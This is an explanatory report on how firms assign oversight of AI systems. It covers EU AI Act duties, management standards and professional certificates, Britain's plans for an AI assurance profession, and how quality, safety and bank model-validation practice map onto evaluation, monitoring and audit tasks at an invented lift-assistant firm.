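Employers can give an AI oversight job any title, so firmer definitions of the work may come from outside the firm. Laws impose duties, such as having someone who can stop an AI system. Management standards describe how an organisation should run its AI work as a whole. Personal certificates show that someone has met a professional body's requirements, usually by passing an exam. The three are easily confused. The lift company could have a certified management system without any certified engineers, and neither kind of certificate would prove that the company meets its legal duties.

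### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full definitions of both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The lift company would be both for its restart agent, because it developed the agent and its own service department uses it.

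Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU safety law already regulates, or safety components of such products. Lifts are among those products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The preamble to the amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. But the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

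A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lift company releases an AI door camera in 2027 and never redesigns it, the duties may never apply to that model. This exemption helps less if the company updates a product's AI every few months, although it is unclear how large an update has to be to end it.

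Under the amended definition, AI in a lift is a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, AI meant only for assistance, efficiency or convenience does not have a safety purpose. A camera that holds the doors open for a wheelchair is clearly meant for safety. The restart agent is harder to classify, because the company wants it to reduce mechanics' visits, but a restart after a door fault could injure someone. The examples below assume that it counts as high-risk.

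Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The technician who oversees the restart agent must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it in a way that leaves the lift safe. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

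Article 26, which covers the use of AI systems, comes closest to describing a job. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The July amendments left the competence and training requirements in place, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes. If the technician watches the agent's restarts on a screen but has to ring her manager before she can stop one, she lacks authority, even if she is well trained, and the company is probably in breach. The article does not define how much competence is enough or require a certificate as proof.

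Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover 13 subjects, including design control and verification, quality control and quality assurance, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after sale, and reporting of serious incidents. The last of the 13 is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Much of this list would be familiar to the lift company's quality manager. A provider that already needs a quality management system under other EU product law may add the AI requirements to that system.

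Article 4 already applies, and it covers every AI system, including the mechanics' assistant. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge and skill to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The EU softened the duty because of the burden on firms, particularly small ones. Mondaq interprets the duty to mean that companies should document their training but need not certify each person's competence. The lift company could probably comply by running a short course on when to doubt the assistant's answers and recording who attended.

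| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires of people | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All providers and deployers | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets a person understand, overrule and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | Written responsibilities for managers and staff | December 2027 or August 2028 |
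| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Some of these duties may become lighter for products such as lifts. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well. In those cases it can limit the AI Act's duties, including those in Articles 14 and 17 but not those in Articles 4 or 26. The lift company might therefore be able to rely on lift safety law for parts of the agent's design, but its service department would still need competent people to oversee the agent.

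### No required job title

None of the four articles requires a particular job title. In Britain, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, similarly says that no single regulatory requirement determines who in an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and that teams in risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit often share the responsibility.

Some EU laws require organisations to fill specific jobs. The General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss them for doing their job. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with either a relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience. In both cases, the experience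 must be in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices.

The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the authorised representative, who acts for a provider based outside the EU. But the representative can be a company, and the definition includes no qualifications. A manufacturer that has to comply with the Act can therefore assign the required work to a safety engineer, a trained technician or a newly hired AI specialist. This supports the view that existing professions will absorb the work, at least until a regulator decides that a firm's overseers were not competent and explains why.

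### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. It has the same main structure as ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Under both, an organisation defines its aims, assigns responsibilities, plans for risks, trains people, controls its operations, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. If the lift company already follows ISO 9001, it has procedures for most of this. The employee who audits its purchasing records once a year can audit its records of prompt changes in the same way.

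The company would still have some new work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, as well as its own business. It must then compare its safeguards with an annex of 38 controls, such as documenting the data behind a system and giving staff a way to report concerns, and justify any it leaves out. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar annex, so a security manager may find this part easier than a quality manager would.

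Both standards have much the same requirements for staff. The organisation must work out what competence the work needs, make sure that people have it, and keep evidence that they do. Senior managers must assign responsibilities but can choose anyone. ISO 9001 required firms to appoint a "management representative" for quality until its 2015 edition dropped the requirement.

A company that wants a certificate pays a certification body to audit its management system. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and adds that the people who audit and decide on certificates must understand AI. Of the standards discussed here, it comes closest to defining what an AI auditor must know, but it applies to the certification body, which has to judge whether its auditors know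 enough.

A national accreditation body then checks the certification body. In September 2025 Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, was close to accrediting a first group of seven certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001, including the British Standards Institution (BSI), and 12 more were applying. Its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. If nobody has accredited the body that certified the lift company, the hospital group has only that body's word that its auditors were competent.

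Even an accredited certificate covers the organisation and not its products. BSI sells a separate service for testing applications built on language models. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI introduced it in October 2026, along with two other product assessments. BSI's testers measure qualities like correctness and factual consistency in the finished application, including the customer's own prompts and data. A hospital group that cares about the assistant's answers should ask for test results like these as well as the management certificate.

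### A European standard for Article 17

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a provider complies with Article 17 of the AI Act. An organisation that follows the ISO standard largely sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, which they opened for public comment in October 2025.

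Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume they meet the corresponding duties unless there is evidence that they don't. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the AI Act's standards were still to come in July 2026, and the postponement was likely to give the standards committee time to finish them.

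The lift company would have to meet the August 2028 deadline even if the standard were late. Its quality manager would have to show how the company's procedures cover each of the 13 subjects in Article 17, without knowing whether a regulator would agree. Assessors are in a similar position. BSI now offers to examine providers of some biometric systems, including their quality management, and to give those that pass an attestation on Article 17. But in October 2026 it was not yet a notified body, the kind of assessor that EU law authorises for this work, so its service could only help providers prepare.

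### Certificates for people

Professional bodies have moved faster than legislators, and several now offer AI certificates. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure IT systems, introduced the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025. The IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, has offered its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential since 2024. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), whose certificates many software testers hold, has one for testing AI systems and another for using generative AI to test software.

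| | ISACA AAIA | IAPP AIGP | ISTQB AI Testing | ISTQB Testing with Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | A current audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own for IT auditors | None | ISTQB's foundation certificate | ISTQB's foundation certificate |
| Syllabus | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | Basics of AI governance, relevant laws and standards, governing development, governing use | Machine learning, data, performance measures, methods for testing AI | Prompting, risks such as invented facts, tools, adoption by a test team |
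| Examination | 90 multiple-choice questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 40 multiple-choice questions | 40 multiple-choice questions |

ISACA and the ISTQB treat AI as a specialism within a profession their candidates have already entered. An engineer at the lift company who has never audited anything cannot get ISACA's credential, however much she knows about AI. The IAPP lets anyone take its examination, so it comes closest to offering direct entry to a new occupation. This fits the job adverts, in which governance looked most like a new occupation, although employers in the privacy study rarely asked for the IAPP's credential.

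The ISTQB's two certificates also correspond to the two uses of AI that engineering firms have to oversee. The AI testing certificate would suit a tester who works on the lift company's failure predictor. The generative AI certificate would suit one who uses a language model to write tests for ordinary door software.

All four examinations are multiple choice, which limits what they can show about practical skill. A candidate may recognise that metamorphic testing helps when nobody knows the right answer, but be unable to write 50 useful pairs of questions for the mechanics' assistant. The ISTQB's AI testing syllabus includes practical exercises, but the examination doesn't require candidates to test anything. An employer would learn more by having a candidate test the assistant for a day and reading the report.

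Other professions have added much shorter courses. In November 2026 the Association for Project Management (APM), a British professional body, introduced two AI certificates, each with six to eight hours of guided study, according to APM's *Keeping people at the centre of AI-enabled projects*. The introductory certificate has no formal prerequisites. The practitioner's certificate covers how to assess AI output and set up governance for a project team. About a day's study can make project managers more careful with AI, but it is unlikely to prepare them to judge a validation report. APM ties its AI guidance to its existing code of conduct, which is consistent with AI being a new subject for an old profession.

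The IAPP has also begun to define the jobs themselves. *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, 30 September 2026) introduces a framework with one part on the executives accountable for AI governance and another on the professionals who do the work. This could be useful because the field lacks a shared description of jobs and skills. But the IAPP also trains and certifies these people, so its definition will tend to match its own courses. A British consortium is working on a rival framework.

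### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has gone further than the EU by deciding to support an AI assurance profession. Its September 2025 roadmap considered three ways to improve the quality of the firms that assess other people's AI.

| Option | What it would check | Main difficulties, according to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person's skills, knowledge and conduct | Needs training and qualifications to support it, and has unclear boundaries with data science, cybersecurity and privacy |
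| Process certification | A method, such as the way a firm carries out a bias audit | Slow and costly, hard to apply to bespoke services, and hard to change as methods improve |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence to test, inspect or certify | Firms' services vary too much for general requirements, and few standards exist |

The government chose professionalisation mainly because it thought the market too immature for process certification or accreditation. On process certification, it cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In a 2021 survey, approval under the scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the cost. Accreditation requires a standard to assess firms against, and the few that exist cover only part of what AI assurance firms do.

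The positive case for professionalisation is weaker. Customers could recognise competent firms by their certified staff, and newcomers could see a route into the work. But the only evidence of demand the UK government mentions is that BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and that the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had developed certificates. Both bodies would expect to help run such a scheme, and neither is a customer. BCS had asked the government to require AI practitioners to be registered, and said in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations featured throughout the government's roadmap.

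The government also found that the quality of existing AI assurance certificates was hard to judge, and that no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them. A British employer therefore could not rely on the British accreditation system to tell a good certificate from a bad one. The finding does not mean that the certificates are poor, because accreditation bodies in other countries also assess organisations that certify people. American associations such as ISACA, for example, have used an American accreditation body for some of their older certificates.

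The British government's research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, suggests that all AI auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, and those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. The research partly supports both sides of the argument about new professions. Britain's official descriptions of existing occupations already contained the individual skills, but none described the combination, and firms trained their auditors in-house because they found little suitable training elsewhere.

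The government thought that setting up a regulated body immediately "may be premature", so it decided to build the parts of a profession first. It planned a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients, with certification or registration to follow. Certification requires a person to learn a subject and show that she knows it, while registration requires a recognised authority to assess her skills and experience against professional standards, as happens with teachers and dentists. The government suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

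### The consortium and its progress

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, led by BCS, for an initial year. Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BCS listed the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. Sue Daley of techUK said her organisation would make sure the work reflected how industry operates.

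As a founding member of the consortium, the CQI gives quality professionals a say in defining the new profession. Its chief executive, Vince Desmond, wants AI assurance to be "anchored in established quality management principles". If he succeeds, a quality auditor might need only some extra training to qualify. The CQI also runs the International Register of Certificated Auditors, which certifies people who audit management systems, so they have a say too. None of the other named founding members is a professional body for accountants or internal auditors, although the consortium also has observers.

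Its work for the first year covers five subjects:

| Subject | What the consortium should produce |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of skills and competencies |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Access to information | The information that assessors need for each kind of assessment |
| Data standards | Recommendations on standards and on compatibility with other countries |
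| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on any future formal recognition |

Under the last subject, members have to consider whether to certify or register people, and how to treat internal as opposed to third-party assurance. The second question matters to engineering firms because a profession limited to outside assessors would exclude most of the people who check AI in those firms. If it also includes in-house staff, the lift company's testers could join without leaving their jobs.

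By early December 2026 the consortium does not seem to have published any of these documents. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way, and noted that the sector still had no professional body to uphold standards. techUK's later paper, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, again mentioned the consortium's work on the profession but named no finished document, and asked the government to support "flexible certification pathways". The consortium's eight founding members have had only six months to agree on a code, but its first year ends in June 2027, and the IAPP has already published its own answer to one of the consortium's main questions.

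### Should certification wait until methods settle?

Certifying people before a field has settled its methods can suggest a consensus that does not exist. For example, an auditor may use a model to grade an AI system's answers after a person has checked a sample of the model's grades. Competent evaluators would disagree about how large that sample should be, because it depends on how often the model errs and how much an error matters. If a certification exam sets the figure at 10 per cent, candidates will learn 10 per cent, and a client such as a hospital group will assume that an auditor who checked 10 per cent did the job properly.

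The government used a form of this argument, but only against certifying processes. It warned that certifying an assurance process might imply agreement where none exists, and that a certified firm would find it harder to change its methods as practice improved. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If so, training and certifying people to use those tools could spread the same mistakes.

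There are reasons to treat certificates for people differently from certificates for audits. A certificate for a bias audit fixes one method, whereas a certified auditor can change hers when a better one appears. Some of her duties are also more settled than AI testing. She must not judge her own work, should choose records at random, and must report what she could not examine. Financial auditors have followed similar rules for decades, and a code of ethics can require them without endorsing any particular test of a language model.

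Such a certificate would be accurate but less useful. It would show the hospital group that the auditor is independent and careful, but not whether she can find the one question in a hundred that draws a dangerous answer from the assistant. The hospital group most wants to know about that ability, and examiners are least able to test it. A register could mislead customers in the same way, which may be why California's must state that a listing is not an endorsement.

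ISACA, the IAPP and the ISTQB already certify people and will continue whatever the consortium does. If the consortium waited until evaluators agreed on their methods, employers would go on choosing among certificates whose quality the government found hard to judge. A sensible compromise would be to certify the settled skills first, require renewal every year or two, and add technical testing once there are agreed measurements to examine people on. NPL has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop those measurements while work on the profession continues. How much a British certificate can show about its holder will depend largely on which is finished first.

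## Which of this work do existing quality and safety staff already do?

No law or certificate yet specifies which employee should oversee AI, so each firm has to divide the work among the people it has or can hire. An invented firm, for example, has 60 engineers: 50 developers, seven testers, two safety engineers and a quality manager. It sells lift maintenance companies an AI assistant that tells their technicians how to diagnose and repair faults. It rents the language model from a supplier, and coding agents write much of the software around it. The firm makes no lifts, but a wrong answer from its assistant could still lead a technician to put a hand into moving machinery.

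### Eight tasks at the invented firm

Someone at the firm has to do each of the eight tasks in the table. The new job titles come from employers' adverts and consultants' forecasts. The last column lists only what the person in the existing job would have to learn or do differently.

| Task | Existing job | New title that claims it | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Product manager, with the quality manager | AI product manager | An agreed failure rate for each kind of answer, instead of one correct result |
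| Evaluation set | Test engineer | Evaluation engineer | Sampling questions, grading free text and checking the grader |
| Hazard analysis | Safety engineer | AI governance and risk specialist | Harm from a fluent wrong answer when nothing has broken |
| Code review | Senior developer | Agent supervisor | More changes to read, and limits on what an agent may touch |
| Release decision | Quality manager | AI model manager or trust officer | Changes that start with the model's supplier |
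| Monitoring for changed behaviour | Operations engineer | AI performance manager | Answers that get worse without an error message |
| Incident investigation | Quality manager, with a safety engineer | Algorithm forensic analyst | Failures that nobody can reliably repeat or fully explain |
| Audit | Quality systems auditor | AI auditor | Judging evidence from statistical tests |

The case for a new job is weakest for acceptance criteria, code review and audit. Quality managers already work with failure rates. A screw manufacturer, for example, agrees with its customers on a tolerable share of defects. Coding agents make acceptance criteria more important but don't change who should write them. Nguyen and Nguyen cite evidence that teams using AI work three to five times faster, but that agents' output gets much worse without a rigorous specification. That speed figure is far above the 30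 per cent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. Nguyen and Nguyen also recommend linking each part of a design to the requirement it serves, which safety engineers already do. The main difficulty with code review is finding enough time for it. A firm of this size would probably hire an outside auditor, whatever the job was called.

### The contested tasks

The evaluation set is where a specialist has the best claim. Suppose one question in 200 concerns hydraulic lifts. If the firm tested the assistant on 300 real questions, chosen at random, there would be a 22 per cent chance that none of them concerned a hydraulic lift. A good tester would therefore look for rare cases on purpose and might include 100 questions about hydraulic lifts. If the assistant passes 90 of those and 196 of the other 200, its raw pass rate is 286 out of 300, or 95 per cent. Weighted by how often technicians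 ask each kind of question, the rate is

0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.98 ≈ 0.98

The higher figure describes what customers will experience overall but doesn't show that one answer in ten about hydraulic lifts is bad, so the firm should report the two groups separately. Testers are used to looking for rare cases and statisticians to weighting samples, but few people in either job do both. A capable tester could learn the weighting in weeks. Designing good questions and checking an automatic grader take longer to learn, so the firm might reasonably hire one evaluation engineer to work with its testers.

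Hazard analysis belongs more to safety engineers than to quality staff. One method safety engineers use, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from chemical plants and uses guide words to suggest how each step of a process could go wrong. It also works on a repair instruction. "No" would cover the assistant leaving out the step that isolates the power, "other than" giving the procedure for a different lift, and "before" telling the technician to test the doors before refitting a guard.

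Functional safety traditionally concerns malfunctions, but an assistant can give bad advice while working exactly as its developers built it. Car makers had the same problem with cameras that worked as designed but failed to recognise a pedestrian in low sun, and they now have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such harm. Car safety engineers also rate how easily a driver could avoid the harm. For an AI assistant, the equivalent question is whether the technician would notice a missing step. An experienced technician isolates the power out of habit, but an apprentice might not, and either may check less carefully after 500 good answers.

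The firm cannot avoid the hazard analysis by blaming the assistant. Desmond describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. An AI governance specialist could make sure the firm does the analysis, but she would need to know about lifts to do it herself.

Monitoring is divided between two existing jobs. An operations engineer watches whether the service is running and how quickly it responds, and an assistant can answer within two seconds, without an error, and be wrong. Quality staff have a better tool in the control chart, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to separate real changes in a factory process from ordinary variation. Suppose a technician grades 200 of the assistant's answers every week and normally finds 6 per cent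 unsatisfactory. The conventional upper limit is three standard errors above that:

0.06 + 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.11

So 23 or more bad answers in a week would signal that something has changed. But if the true rate rises from 6 to 9 per cent, the chart will take about seven weeks on average to show it. If technicians ask 5,000 questions a week, they will have received about 1,100 extra bad answers by then. The firm can shorten the delay by grading more answers and by rerunning its evaluation set whenever it learns that the model has changed. An "AI performance manager" would do much the same, so the new title adds little here beyond making one person responsible.

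The dispute over the release decision is about who has the authority to hold back a release. The quality manager already has it, and one person with that power is probably enough for 60 engineers. The new difficulty is that the supplier may withdraw the current version of its model on a date the firm did not choose. The quality manager then has to decide whether the new version is good enough and, if not, whether to switch suppliers or suspend part of the service.

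### Where quality staff and AI teams each fall short

Suppose a technician reports that the assistant explained how to replace a door motor without telling him to isolate the power. A developer adds a sentence to the prompt, asks the question again, gets a good answer and publishes the change that afternoon. This closes the complaint, but nobody knows why the assistant left out the instruction.

Quality staff would carry out a root-cause analysis, often using the "five whys" method of asking why until the answer is something the firm can change. The assistant left out the instruction because the page it retrieved came from an old edition of the manual that did not contain it. A customer had uploaded that edition to the assistant's library, and the upload succeeded because nobody checks the dates of uploaded manuals. The remedy is to check editions, as factories do with their drawings. The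 developer's extra sentence might have fixed the answer about door motors but left 40 other obsolete manuals in the library.

The method works less well if the manual was correct and the assistant leaves out the instruction in 3 of every 100 runs. The chain of whys then stops at the model, because nobody can point to the faulty part. The model will give an explanation if asked, but it may not be the real cause. The quality manager has to treat the fault as a rate. If someone changes the prompt and asks the question another 100 times, there is only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no omissions if the change made no difference. Seeing none is therefore fairly good evidence that the change worked for this question, but it doesn't show whether the change worked for others. A safer remedy is an ordinary program that displays the warning with every procedure that requires it, whatever the model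 writes.

Change control has similar strengths and weaknesses. A quality department keeps a list of everything that affects the product, requires approval for changes, and records which version each customer had on a given day. An AI team that edits prompts in a supplier's web page may have none of this. The invented firm's list should include the prompt, the model's version and settings, and the library of manuals. It should also include the coding agents' instruction files and permissions, because they affect how the firm makes its software.

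Quality staff normally decide what to retest by tracing what a change could affect. A tester can often show that a new invoice format won't affect the search function. She can't do this for a prompt change, because one new sentence could alter any answer, so she has to rerun the whole evaluation set. Running 300 questions five times each produces 1,500 answers. Grading them by hand at a minute each would take 25 hours, so a model has to do most of the grading while people check a sample.

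Safety engineers already have rules for software tools that could apply to coding agents. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a car maker to consider whether a tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If later checks would almost certainly catch it, the firm does not have to qualify the tool, which means producing separate evidence that it is reliable. By this reasoning, a firm with strong tests can accept code from an unpredictable agent, unless the same agent can write or change those tests. The rules suit a fixed version of a tool better than an online agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

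The firm is weakest at supplier control. A lift manufacturer visits the factory that makes its brakes, inspects deliveries, and expects a warning before the factory changes its process. A firm with 60 engineers will not get to inspect a large AI developer, but it can test each new version of the model before customers use it. It can also choose a supplier that keeps old versions available and gives a date for withdrawing them. An AI team that chooses a model on its test scores and price may not think to ask about old versions or withdrawal dates.

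### How separate an assessor has to be

The most dangerous of these tasks should be checked by someone other than the person who does them. Functional safety standards have some of the most detailed rules about how independent the checker must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as the interlock that cuts a lift motor's power when a door is open. A function that has to remove more risk gets a higher level, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

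The table's limits, which are for functions that have to act only occasionally, and the assessors that the standard requires come from Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from an automation supplier that sells such assessments. The last column gives the calculated number of failure-free tests needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function meets its limit.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Assessor | Tests without a failure |
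|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | An independent person | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | An independent person, or preferably an independent department | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | An independent department, or preferably an independent organisation | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | An independent organisation | 29,956 |

IEC 61508 recommends the more independent assessor where, for example, the technology is new or the design is complex, as would be the case for most systems that contain a language model.

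The last column helps explain why safety engineers avoid relying on such a model as the safeguard. The tests would have to represent real use, and the firm would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. For ordinary software, the standard requires stricter methods of design, programming and testing at higher levels. It doesn't rely on measured failure rates, because software doesn't wear out like a relay and its faults are design mistakes. The stricter methods assume engineers can examine the program's logic, which they can't do with a language model.

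The assessor does more than run tests. According to Yokogawa, she checks that the project has done all its verification, that everyone involved was competent, that the system meets its safety requirements, and that no safety problem remains open. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) stresses that she should do this at several stages, not only at the end. James Lynskey, the consultant who wrote it, says that many firms discover their assessors are not independent enough only when the assessors already work inside the project teams and reporting lines are hard to change. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a reason to warn about this, but firms could easily make the same mistake with AI, because the only evaluation engineer available to assess a prompt may have helped write it.

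A small firm can struggle to find anyone independent among its own staff. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* notes that some companies may have to look outside the company even for an independent person or department. A large company may be able to use its own staff as an independent organisation if their unit has separate management and resources. So the standard does not always require an outside assessor, even for SIL 4.

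ISO 26262 grades cars' safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid it. At level C, the assessor must come from a different team and have a different immediate superior. At level D, the assessor must also be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. According to 42how, a car-industry website, reviewers also check individual documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety plan, against the standard for correctness, completeness and consistency. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance, but warns that compliance is not generally enough to make a product safe.

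In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. It covers, among other things, safety requirements for an AI component, the data used to train and test it, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a car maker can extend its existing safety process instead of setting up a separate one for AI.

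Functional safety has adopted a technology that many engineers distrusted before. Lundteigen (2026) writes in *Functional Safety*, a university text, that safety systems used simple electrical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers doubted that software belonged in safety systems because they thought it was harder to understand and verify than wiring, and too easy to modify. They also worried that faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and they had no accepted way to develop software for safety systems. Engineers now raise very similar objections to AI.

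The industry worked out methods during the 1990s and published IEC 61508 in 1998. The discipline kept its job titles and basic process but had to learn a great deal about software. This is a good precedent for absorbing AI into existing professions, though it took more than a decade. Programmable controllers were easier to absorb in one respect, because engineers can read the instructions they follow.

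### Builders and validators in banks

Bank regulators in the United States have issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. The original guidance, SR 11-7 of April 2011, called for Federal Reserve examiners and banks to expect "a degree of independence from model development and use" in validation, including for models that banks bought. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. Many large banks responded by setting up separate validation teams, and "model validator" became a recognised job in banking. The guidance therefore helped to create a specialism, although the specialists came largely from the same quantitative background as the people who built the models.

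On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to have their criticisms acted on. The guidance also recognises that model developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. As in other industries, internal auditors generally do not repeat the validation.

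But SR 26-2 puts less emphasis on structure. It says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach as more proportionate and less prescriptive than the old one. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says banks will not face criticism simply for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators attribute the revision to 15 years of supervision, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They give no data on whether banks with separate validation teams found more errors, so the revision reflects informed opinion about what matters and doesn't show that separation is unnecessary.

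The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call new and rapidly changing, without explaining what should replace the usual expectations. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that examiners will ask about these systems anyway, including how a bank tests them and who challenges them.

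On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term (OCC, 2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Examiners should consider how AI affects the risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance, and expect stricter controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

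Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes an illustrative four-tier risk scale. Tier 4, the lowest risk, is for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems that have considerable autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Under the framework, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), validating a generative AI system or an agent only once may not be enough.

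The OCC's advice on human reviewers and suppliers would also be useful outside banking. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what a system does, and that clicking a button to approve it may not count as oversight. By that standard, the invented firm should not count a technician as a safeguard merely because he reads the system's answer before starting work. An apprentice alone in a lift shaft, for example, may lack both the expertise and the time to question the answer.

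The framework encourages banks to consider whether their supplier contracts require notice of important changes to a model, who is responsible for its errors, and whether the bank may test, restrict or stop using it. National Law Review adds that a supplier may put new AI functions into an existing product without the bank recognising the risk. The invented firm could use the same list, although it has much less power than a large bank to change a supplier's contract.

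Bank regulators and safety standards both tie the need for independent review to the possible harm, and the firm could apply this rule without copying either system. A colleague might approve a change to the assistant's greeting, while a tester who did not write the prompt might approve a change to its answers about work in the shaft. If the firm wanted the assistant to operate a lift, it should hire an outside assessor.

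### Three ways to organise the work

The firm could train its seven testers and two safety engineers to oversee AI instead of creating new posts. These staff already know the product and the customers, and the quality manager can already stop a release. One procedure would cover every change, whether made by a developer, a coding agent or the model's supplier. This is also the cheapest option, and functional safety took on software in the same way.

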